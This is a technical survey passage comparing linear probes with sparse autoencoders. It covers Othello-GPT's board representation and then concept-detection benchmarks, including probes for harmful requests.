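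*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, the best-known model of this kind. Researchers have since tried both methods on it, and both did badly at first. Linear probes could not read the colors of the discs until researchers changed the labels, after which the probes were almost perfect. A sparse autoencoder then found only 9 of 180 properties that linear probes could read.

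### A model trained only on moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board, played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each game starts with four discs in the center, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color. The player then flips the trapped discs. A move can therefore change squares some distance away, and one disc can change color many times in a game.

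Othello-GPT has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained no boards, colors, rules, or information about which moves are good.

The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether the model had memorized its training games, the team trained another version without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This version's error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%.

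The model has only eight layers, and games last up to 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time, the way a programmer would. It was therefore unclear whether the model represented the board at all.

### Probes for black and white

Li and colleagues labeled every square as black, white or empty after each move and trained probes to predict these labels. Even at the best layer, their linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares. On a copy of the model with random weights, the lowest error was 26.7%, so training the model had made linear probes only slightly more accurate.

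A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of ReLU units did far better. Its error fell to 1.7% on the trained model but stayed above 25% on the random one. The random model was a control for the possibility that a flexible probe might work out the board from the list of moves by itself. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, so such a probe should have succeeded on the random model too. The team concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

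They also tested whether the model uses this information by adjusting the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified one square as a different color. The model's predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that board.

### Probes for mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is then "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. The best accuracies across layers were:

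| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The linear probe's accuracy with the old labels stayed at about 75% from the second layer tested to the last. With the new labels, it rose steadily through the model and reached about 99% halfway through.

The new directions also made it easy to change the model's predictions. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. Without any intervention there were 2.72 errors on average. Li's method of editing through the nonlinear probe reduced this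 to 0.12, and adding the linear direction reduced it to 0.10. For removing a disc, the linear method had 0.02 errors and the nonlinear one 0.11.

Other work supports the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear board representation that affects the model's predictions at certain layers about halfway through the network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model keeps a second copy of the board representation. The researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three labels.

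### Why the labels mattered so much

The two sets of labels seem to contain nearly the same information, since you can convert "mine" to "black" or "white" if you know whose turn it is. But a linear probe can't do this, because the conversion requires multiplication.

For one occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If we write black as 1 and white as −1, the color of the disc is *m* times *p*:

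| Disc belongs to | *m* | Player to move | *p* | Color (*mp*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | 1 | Black | 1 | Black (1) |
| Player to move | 1 | White | −1 | White (−1) |
| Opponent | −1 | Black | 1 | White (−1) |
| Opponent | −1 | White | −1 | Black (1) |

Suppose the activation contains *m* and *p* along two directions. A linear probe computes a weighted sum *αm + βp + γ*, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The sums for the two black cases are *α + β + γ* and *−α − β + γ*, and the sums for the two white cases are *α − β + γ* and *−α + β + γ*. Each pair adds up to 2*γ*, but the black total would have to be positive and the white total negative, so no choice of weights works. This is the same argument as the parallelogram constraint in two-digit addition, where a single threshold feature could not detect a sum of 5.

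A line can still put three of the four cases on the correct side, but if the four cases are equally common, training won't produce even that solution. Half the discs that are "mine" are black, as are half of those that are "yours", and whose turn it is doesn't predict color on its own either. Because color is uncorrelated with both *m* and *p*, least squares and logistic regression set both weights to zero. Adding more training games doesn't change this. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, calls this a "pathological example" for linear probes, because the direction that separates black from white reverses at every move.

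The black-and-white probe got as much as 75% of the squares right, and most of that score probably comes from the empty squares. The board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so over the 59 positions the model receives, an average of 34 squares are occupied and 30 are empty. A probe that recognizes every empty square and guesses the color of every disc would average 30 + 17 = 47 of the 64 squares right, or 73%. Real games aren't perfectly balanced, so a probe can do slightly better, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports 76% for a linear decoder that uses only where discs were placed and ignores all flips.

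### What the nonlinear probe had learned

Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe read *m* and *p* from the activation and combined them. A hidden layer of ReLU units can easily do this, because

*mp = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1*

for all four cases in the table. If *m* and *p* are equal, one of the two units gives 2 and the result is 1. If they differ, both units give 0 and the result is −1. Two hidden units per square are therefore enough to turn a linear code for "mine" into an accurate prediction of "black".

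Testing the probe on a random model could not have exposed this problem. The probe's failure there showed that it wasn't working out the whole board from the moves. But the random model has no direction for *m*, so the test couldn't show whether the probe was doing one last multiplication on the trained model.

The editing experiments couldn't show whether the model represents the board linearly either. They change an activation until a nonlinear probe's output switches from black to white, and one way to do that is to reverse *m* for that square. The model would then respond correctly even though it represents ownership linearly. Both studies are good evidence that the model uses the board, but only the second explains simply how the model stores it.

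Nanda tested this explanation directly by training one linear probe for piece color on positions where black was about to move and another on positions where white was. With *p* fixed, color equals *m* in one set and −*m* in the other, so a linear probe should work on each. Both probes were nearly perfect in the middle of the game, and their directions were nearly opposite. A probe trained on one set also worked fairly well on the other once its black and white outputs were swapped.

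### How Nanda found the new labels

Nanda already expected models in general to represent properties as directions. A truly nonlinear representation of the board would have been strong evidence against that view. The alternative was that the model linearly represented some simpler property, from which the nonlinear probe computed the colors. This reasoning suggested that there was a better target for a probe than the colors, but it didn't identify that target.

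Nanda began the exploration by taking the first 30 moves of a game and changing the last one so that a move to the square C0 went from legal to illegal (rows in this notation run from 0 to 7). He then used patching, copying the activations of individual neurons from one version into the other, to find which neurons accounted for the difference. Patching just neuron 1393 in layer 5 restored about 75% of it.

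Nanda then looked at the 1% of moves in 50 games on which this neuron was most active. In some of these positions, D1 was white and E2 was black, while in others the colors were reversed, depending on whose turn it was. Averaging the boards without adjusting for this would have obscured the pattern. After Nanda reversed the colors on every other move, the neuron consistently responded to an opponent's disc on D1 and one of the player's own on E2.

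The probe directions later completed the neuron's description by adding that C0 is empty. The three squares are adjacent on a diagonal, so a disc placed on C0 would trap the one on D1. The neuron therefore detects a reason why C0 is a legal move, and it raises C0's score. The same neuron works for both players because the discs are represented as "mine" and "yours". If they were represented as black and white, the model would need a separate neuron for each player's turns.

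Nanda had already seen a hint of this in attention heads that attended only to every other move, but did not recognize its meaning at the time. Nanda and colleagues later described some heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

The core results took about 20 hours of work and didn't use a dictionary. Still, as in the line-breaking study, researchers found the right target by examining parts of the model before deciding what those parts should represent, and then went back to probes. In Othello-GPT, ordinary neurons were interpretable enough for this approach. Nanda could also reconstruct the exact board behind every example, which made it easy to sort the neuron's activating examples in a new way.

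### Structure that the new probes leave out

The new labels do not fully describe what the model represents. Nanda and colleagues found another linear property, whether the latest move has just flipped a disc, which a probe could read with an F1 score of up to 0.97. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds), and its maximum is 1. Subtracting the "flipped" direction changed the model's predictions in the expected way, reducing the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

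They also found that the model does not always work out the whole board before it predicts moves. From about move 30, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes read all 64 squares correctly. Few squares are empty late in the game, and most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough to predict them. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so they suggest that the model uses several mechanisms at once.

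Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, point to another limitation. A standard probe has a separate direction for every combination of square and contents, 64 × 3 = 192 in all, and nothing in it indicates that two of those directions concern the same square. Their probe splits each combination into parts. It learns a vector *r* for each square and a vector *f* for each of the three possible contents, and turns the activation into a matrix *B*. The score for a particular square and contents is then

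*r · Bf*

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 learned numbers, compared with 98,304 for the standard one. The vectors for the squares lay on a curved surface that preserved the order of the board's rows and columns. Lee and colleagues could calculate 192 ordinary directions from the probe's parts, and these matched independently trained linear probes almost perfectly. That match is expected when each square's vector has 64 dimensions, because the new probe can then reproduce any set of linear probes. The layout of the squares is better evidence of shared structure, and it suggests that the accurate "mine" and "yours" directions come from a more organized representation.

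Another way to avoid choosing labels is to compare models with each other. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello games and found that their activations were highly similar after alignment with learned linear maps. They consider this stronger evidence than probing that such models learn the board layout. But the activations could also be similar because the models all represent the list of past moves, and the similarity does not show whether they represent discs by color or by owner.

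### A dictionary finds nine features out of 180

Othello-GPT is known to represent the board linearly, so it became a natural test for sparse autoencoders. If a dictionary recovers the properties that a model represents, it should contain features for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on particular squares.

Robert Huben, who writes as Robert Aizi, tested this with colleagues in 2024. They trained their own copy of Othello-GPT, then trained linear probes on layer 6 using the new labels. To compare probes with features, they used the AUC to measure how well each one detected a given property. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Of the 192 probe directions, 180 had an AUC above 0.9. The other 12 belonged to the four center squares, which are never empty.

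They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the same layer. On an average position, about 12% of the features were active, and the reconstructions left 17% of the variance unexplained. Only nine features reached an AUC of 0.9 for any of the 180 properties.

All nine detected whether a square was empty, which is one of the easiest properties to compute. Once a player has moved to a square, it stays occupied, so the model only has to check whether the corresponding token has appeared. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention heads. The best feature for who owns a disc had an AUC of 0.86, and it was for a corner, where discs can never be flipped. The best feature away from the corners, where the model has to track flips, had an AUC of 0.83.

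To test whether this result was due to chance, Huben trained the autoencoder ten times with different starting weights and a different order of training data. The accurate features were consistently for the same areas of the board, mostly the squares around the center and the corners. Some runs did find accurate features for who owned a corner disc. The autoencoder evidently learned some board properties more easily than others, and changing the random start did not make it learn the rest.

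The team later raised the count to 33 of 180 by training on earlier layers and by letting each feature use different directions in the encoder and decoder, which the original autoencoder had not allowed. Most of the improvement came from the choice of layer, so the first count was low partly because the team had looked in an unsuitable place, a mistake also made in the line-breaking study. But even the revised dictionaries missed more than four-fifths of the properties.

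### Objections to the test

One objection was that the experiment was too small. Huben's team had trained the autoencoder on 100,000 games, and a critic suggested using 10 or 100 times as many. The team's copy of Othello-GPT was also weaker than the original. It had trained on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and 5% of its predictions were illegal moves, compared with 0.01% for the original. The probes got 10% of the squares wrong, so the board representation was less accurate.

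However, the weaker model doesn't seem to explain the result. Another group had reported very similar findings after training autoencoders of several sizes, with different sparsity penalties, on layer 6 of the original Othello-GPT.

A more fundamental objection is that we may have no reason to expect a feature for each square. The model's task is to predict legal moves, and by layer 6 it may mostly represent combinations of squares that make a move legal. Huben also looked for features for legal moves, but many of the candidates detected empty squares instead. A legal move requires an empty square, so a feature that detects empty squares also scores fairly well as a detector of legal moves.

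The sparsity penalty also discourages features for single squares. Every square is always empty, "mine" or "yours", so a dictionary with one feature for each of the 192 possibilities would have 64 active at once, a third of the total. When three discs in a row often have the same owner, one feature for all three can replace three separate ones and reduce the penalty. Leask and colleagues' example of a feature for "blue square" shows the same effect. Huben found a feature that was most active when five neighboring squares in a line, F2 to F6, were all white, and less active when the squares next to them, E2 to E6, were. This feature is easy to understand but is a poor detector for any one of those squares.

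Huben accepted that researchers cannot choose how a model divides up its world. But the probes had shown that a simple set of linear properties exists and that the model uses it. Huben concluded from the experiment that a dictionary can produce understandable features and still miss properties that people would want to find. This conclusion is fair, but the count of nine doesn't measure how much of the board the dictionary missed, because several features might represent a square together even if none does so alone.

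### Rebuilding the board from many features

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 autoencoders, each with 4,096 or 8,192 features, on layer 6 of the original Othello-GPT, and about as many autoencoders on a chess model. They then scored each dictionary in two ways.

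Their measure of coverage resembles Huben's count. For each property of the board, such as a disc of one color on D3, it takes the highest F1 score of any single feature, then averages these scores over all the properties. A dictionary gets a perfect score only if it has one accurate feature for each property.

The other measure, board reconstruction, uses all the features together. For each feature, the researchers find every property it predicts with at least 95% precision on a set of training positions. In a new position, they assume a property is present if any feature that predicts it is active, and compare the resulting board with the real one.

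The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose D3 holds one of the player's own discs in 40 out of 100 positions, and four features are each active in a different 10 of those 40, perhaps because each also requires a particular disc next to D3. Each feature has perfect precision but is active in only a quarter of the cases, so its F1 score is 0.4. Together they cover all 40, so their combined F1 score is 1.

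The best scores on Othello were:

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a random model | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

So the best dictionaries kept most of the board but spread it over many features. Huben was right that few single features match a square, but that count doesn't show that the rest of the board was missing. The low score on a random model shows that the result depends on what Othello-GPT has learned. Karvonen and colleagues still conclude from the remaining gap that the autoencoders don't capture everything the model represents about the board.

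The coverage score may understate how well individual features do. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used the same scoring code and noticed that it divides by 192 properties even though it ignores the 64 for empty squares, so the highest possible score is 0.67. If this also applies to the dictionaries in the table, a coverage of 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 score of 0.78. The linear probe's 0.99 can't have been calculated this way, so the gap between the dictionaries and the probe would be smaller than it looks.

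Reconstructing the board also takes labels. The researchers have to know what is on every square in the training positions to find out which properties each feature predicts, and they could have trained probes with the same information. They can therefore use the method to test what a dictionary contains, but not to discover the board without already knowing about it.

The researchers found that features usually describe discs relative to the player about to move, so they only used activations from just before white's turn, where "mine" always means white. If they had mixed both players' turns and labeled the discs by color, a perfect feature for "mine" would have been right about black only half the time and would have failed the 95% test. Still, the player-relative features suggest that a dictionary could have pointed Li's team toward the right labels, though the evidence is weak because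 by 2024 everyone working on the model knew what to look for.

The usual measures of a dictionary's quality did not show how much of the board it captured. Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on the trade-off between using few active features and preserving the model's ability to predict moves from the reconstructions, but those with 8,192 had better board scores.

### Later comparisons of dictionaries and probes

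The type of autoencoder also matters. Cao and colleagues compared eight types, each with 8,192 features, on layer 5 of the original model. Among versions with similar sparsity (184 to 260 active features per position), board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. A linear probe on the same layer got 99.4% of the squares right. A researcher who tried one type and got a poor result could easily conclude that dictionaries in general work poorly.

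In the same study, Cao and colleagues found that some dictionaries were better than the raw activations for detecting illegal moves without labels. They took legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one. They then measured how far the activation moved from one token to the next and compared this with the usual distance at the same point in legal games. An unusually short distance suggested an illegal move. This method gave an AUC of 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the feature strengths from the best autoencoder.

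A linear probe trained on examples of legal and illegal moves reached 0.94 on its own test set, so labels were still very useful. But the result shows that a dictionary can be useful even when its individual features don't match the categories researchers had in mind.

In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for dictionaries, concluding that sparse autoencoders reveal structure that linear probes don't. They retrained Othello-GPT and compared the two methods at each layer. The probes became more accurate with depth, but this revealed little about how the layers differ. The autoencoders had many features for corners and edges in layer 1, and more for the central squares in layers 2 and 4.

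The researchers used different measures for the autoencoders and the probes. For the autoencoders, they counted features that predicted a square's contents with an AUC above 0.7, a much looser standard than Huben's 0.9. For the probes, they counted neurons whose weights pointed in a similar direction to the probe's. A difference between the two maps could therefore come from the difference between features and neurons, or from the difference between the measures.

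Du and colleagues also looked for features that detect stable discs, which neither player can flip for the rest of the game. They found the most such features in layers 2 to 4. They first had to calculate which discs were stable in 104,000 positions, so this search used labels for a chosen target, as a probe does. The features also varied between two runs with different random starts. The researchers acknowledge that the features might instead respond to simpler patterns, such as discs in corners and along edges.

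*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, examines how the features change through a model. The thesis uses a model trained on a smaller, 6 by 6 board and compares sparse autoencoders with transcoders. For each feature, it fits a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the game, to predict when the feature is active. These are the shares of features that the trees predicted almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99:

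| Dictionary | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 58.1% | 1.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 35.8% | 6.8% |

The model's move predictions hardly changed when the dictionaries replaced the original computations, so the drop doesn't mean the later dictionaries failed to capture what the model needs. More powerful classifiers made little difference. The thesis attributes the main difficulty to the list of questions, which lacked suitable descriptions for 13% to 20% of the features. Those features may correspond to something simple that nobody thought to include.

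This is close to the problem Li's team had with black and white. Training a dictionary doesn't require a target variable, but naming its features automatically requires a list of candidate properties, and that list can be wrong in the same way as a probe's labels. If the list had contained only the colors of the discs, a clean feature for "mine" would have seemed to have no clear meaning.

Huben's team could count the missing features only because probes had already shown that the model represents 180 properties of the board. Without that list, the dictionary might have seemed successful, since it explained 83% of the variance and had some easily understood features. Li's team had no similar way to know that a small change to their labels would make a linear probe nearly perfect. A poor result from either method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a simple representation of something,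 especially if the researcher has tried only one set of labels or one kind of dictionary.

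## Detecting a concept that is already named: where probes do better

Once researchers had the right labels, linear probes recovered the board state in Othello-GPT more accurately than any dictionary did. Practical work on language models often starts from a similar position, since someone who wants to detect spam or harmful requests knows what to look for and usually has at least a few labeled examples. Three studies from 2025 compared dictionaries with ordinary probes on tasks like these, and the probes did better in all three.

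### 113 classification tasks

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a tweet is happy, whether a named athlete plays basketball, or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and saved the last token's activation at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best.

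The researchers classified texts with a dictionary by passing each activation through a sparse autoencoder and picking the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They then trained a logistic classifier on only the strengths of those features. They expected this to help when the training data was poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features is less able to learn chance patterns.

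The researchers compared SAE classifiers with five methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score, as someone without the test results would have to, and recorded its test AUC. With so many classifiers, choosing by test score would have rewarded lucky results. They did this first with only the five ordinary methods and then with the SAE classifiers added. If dictionaries are useful, the second score should be higher.

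With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then reduced the training set to as few as two examples, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The SAE classifiers did not meaningfully improve the average score at any setting. To test the effect of mislabeled data, they flipped up to half of the labels. Because this also corrupted the validation data, they compared a single SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, and the SAE classifier was no better on average.

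The team also tested the classifiers for eight tasks on texts that differed systematically from the training texts, and the SAE classifiers often did worse. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The dictionary had a feature that detected it with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French, because the feature did not activate on the French phrase.

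In 2024, Bricken and other Anthropic researchers reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers on one dataset. They used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only its activity on the last token. When Kantamneni's team copied this approach, the share of tasks on which the SAE classifier won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when they also let the ordinary probes use the whole text, through attention probes, the share fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from seeing more tokens.

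The best result for dictionaries involved bad labels. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature seemed to detect ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample. On those disputed sentences, the feature matched the majority more often than logistic regression did. This makes sense because the feature's direction was fixed without using the labels, so it could not learn their mistakes. But logistic regression also found many of the mislabeled sentences, and the two were about equally accurate over the whole test set.

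### 500 concepts from a dictionary's own labels

Kantamneni's team chose its tasks without checking whether the dictionaries had suitable features. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) instead took their concepts from the dictionaries' feature labels on Neuronpedia, so each concept was already the name of a feature. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

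A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, 144 of them for training. The test texts included near misses that used a related word in a different sense. The researchers also tested steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model answers an unrelated request, so that the answer includes the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

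| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two classes' average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

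A feature chosen by its name detected the concept far less well than a probe. Using the training labels to choose a feature from the same dictionary closed about nine-tenths of the gap. Most of the failure therefore came from poor names, which fits the tests of Neuronpedia labels on synthetic text. The best feature was still slightly worse than the probe and only slightly better than a classifier that counted words, so many of the examples could be classified by vocabulary alone.

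For steering, by contrast, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, and the linear probe did worse than the SAE features. A direction that works well for reading a concept can work badly for adding it. Suppose the concept has the direction (1, 0) and an unrelated property has the direction (1, 1). To read the concept without being misled by the unrelated property, a probe needs the direction (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). But (1, −1) equals twice (1, 0) minus (1, 1), so adding it to an activation strengthens the concept and also subtracts the unrelated property. An SAE has separate directions for reading and writing, in its encoder and decoder.

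### Harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts

A monitor for harmful requests has to work on tricks that were not in its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, expected dictionaries to have an advantage here, because a classifier that uses only one or a few features should depend on harmful intent rather than on accidental differences between the training prompts.

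The team trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply anyway, to some harmful prompts. They made other prompts look harmful without being so by adding an instruction that changed the task, such as to count the words in the request. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and had different jailbreaks and harmless instructions.

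Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse. Classifiers that used five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training, but they lost more accuracy than the probes did on the unfamiliar ones, although the team had predicted they would lose less.

The researchers suspected that the dictionaries were at a disadvantage because their training data included none of the model's own chat replies. Further training on such replies improved the dictionaries, but they still did worse than the probes. The dictionaries did, however, help the researchers fix a problem in the probes' training data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the main experiment.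 Otherwise, the probes might have learned to treat a question as a sign of harmlessness and then failed on the new prompts.

After this study, the team made SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that the harmful-intent result would not have been enough on its own to justify this decision. They also cite studies by Kantamneni's and Wu's teams, failed attempts to remove knowledge from models, and defects such as features that miss much of what they seem to detect. They argue that if dictionaries were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. They still expected dictionaries to be useful for exploring unexplained model behavior, and did not rule out returning to the subject.

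### What reconstruction loses

Peng and colleagues' explanation is that a probe trained on raw activations can use all the information in them, while a dictionary's reconstruction contains strictly less. Consistent with this, Smith's team found that probes trained on reconstructions generally did slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations.

A dictionary is also likely to miss concepts that are rare or account for little of the activation, even when those are the concepts we want to detect. If a concept adds a component of length 1 to one activation in 1,000, leaving it out raises the average squared error by only 0.001. Because the dictionary has a limited number of features, training favors the ones that reduce the error most. A probe is trained on labels for the concept, so its training targets that concept however small its share of the activation.

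Kantamneni's comparison of dictionaries fits this account. Classifiers did better with dictionaries that allowed more features to be active at once. They also did better using 128 features than 16, but the total size of the dictionary hardly mattered.

But the argument only shows that the best possible classifier on the features can't beat the best possible classifier on the activations, and a linear probe may be far from the best possible. For instance, if a dictionary for Othello-GPT contained the two ReLU units that compute a disc's color, a linear classifier on its features could detect the color where a linear probe on the activations fails.

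With few labels, the difficulty is choosing the right rule, and discarding information can make that easier. Suppose exactly one of a dictionary's 16,384 features matches a concept perfectly, and each of the others agrees with any given label half the time by chance. After 14 examples, about one wrong feature on average will still fit all the labels. After 20, the chance that any wrong feature still fits is below 2%. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations, which have 3,584 dimensions, can fit almost any labeling of 20 examples, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that it has found the concept.

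A dictionary with clean features should therefore have beaten ordinary probes when Kantamneni's team had only 20 examples, but on average it did not. Perhaps few of the 113 concepts had a closely matching feature. Ordinary probes may also need fewer examples than this calculation suggests, because the penalty on large weights makes them less likely to settle on arbitrary solutions.

People with few positive examples can often get plenty of negative ones, which also helps. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam classifiers on one to ten spam emails. Adding 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than only as many as there were spam emails, raised the average AUC of their five best classifiers by 0.045. They also added spam written by a language model. SAE classifiers kept improving even when this brought the number of positive examples to 10 or 20 times the original, while simple classifiers based on class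 averages got much worse. Dictionaries may therefore be less sensitive to the narrow style of generated text.

A dictionary can also preserve information without any single feature containing it, as with the Othello board. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) found the same in a model that predicts protein structure. A probe on the raw activations detected strands, a common structural element, with an F1 score of 0.82, while the best single feature scored 0.51. But across the structural concepts tested, a probe on all the features together recovered about 97% of the raw probe's score in one part of the model and 82% in another.

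A commenter on Smith's report raised another possibility, similar to an objection to the Othello test. The model's concept of harmful intent may only partly overlap with the dataset's. If so, even a dictionary that faithfully captured the model's concept would score lower than a probe fitted to the dataset.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) rules this out by using artificial activations built from known features, so every target is a true feature. Linear probes detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88, even though SAEs are designed to find this kind of feature. The probes did, however, have millions of labeled activations, far more than anyone would have for harmful intent.

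### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they all come from tasks in which somebody names a concept and then acts on it. A researcher who wants to know which properties of a headline attract readers, or which concepts a model uses to add two numbers, has to find the concepts first. A dictionary provides a list of candidates to search, and this approach has already had some successes.

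They also point out that errors matter less in such a search. Suppose a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about surprise get more clicks. The researchers can then label headlines for surprise directly and check the connection without the feature, so it does no harm if the feature missed half of the surprising headlines. In detection, each of those misses would be a mistake.

Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, had already given a reason to doubt that the two kinds of task are so separate, in an exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not lead to better classifiers than ordinary probes. He thought the experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary is. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing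 that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform probes on unfamiliar prompts.

Nanda replied that a dictionary that did slightly worse than the probes would have been acceptable, but "a gap implies failure to find the right concepts". Either the model does not represent harmful intent as one concept, or the dictionaries were bad at finding it.

If the dictionaries were at fault, the problem also affects the search for unknown concepts, because searching through features can't turn up a concept that has no good feature. The checking that Peng and colleagues describe removes wrong candidates but doesn't reveal missing ones. AxBench can't measure how common such omissions are, because its concepts came from the dictionary. The 113 tasks are better evidence, and they suggest that good matches are far from guaranteed. This weakens the case for relying on a dictionary to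 find everything of a certain kind, such as every dangerous tendency in a model. It matters less to someone who needs a few good hypotheses, and Nanda agreed that most of the promising uses were of this kind.

Marks also described a case that fits neither category well, in which the concept is known but no labels isolate it. Suppose a classifier that predicts professions from short biographies has learned to rely on gender. If gender and profession always go together in the available data, no probe trained on that data can separate them. But a person can read the features the classifier uses, recognize those about gender and remove them. Marks and colleagues had done this successfully, although deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. This particular task was therefore easy, and the method still needs to be tested on a problem that deleting words can't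 solve.

### Smaller gaps in later work

By 2026, dictionaries had narrowed the performance gap with other methods for detecting known concepts, mostly when researchers used labels to choose the features or improved how they trained and applied the dictionary. For a concept with a reasonable number of labels, an ordinary probe is still the better starting point, because it is simpler and no later result shows a large advantage for dictionaries over well-designed probes.

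The clearest gain in steering came from better feature labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features in Gemma-2-9B with tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches in each forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature. In several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model with few extra weights, did in AxBench. These features still did worse than prompting.

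This comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, but the features were tested on forum tags, which were simpler and on which prompting also scored higher. The selection also favored features likely to affect the model's output. So the experiment shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, which AxBench's results had put in doubt, but someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept may not find one that does. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features using their Neuronpedia labels, the results were about as poor as in AxBench.

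In detection, one version of dictionary learning has slightly overtaken ordinary probes. An SAE's encoder computes all the feature strengths in a single step. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, used an older method, sparse coding, which searches for the best few features separately for each activation. They trained classifiers on the results for eight text datasets:

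| Classifier input, Gemma-2-2B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |
| SAE features | 94.63% |

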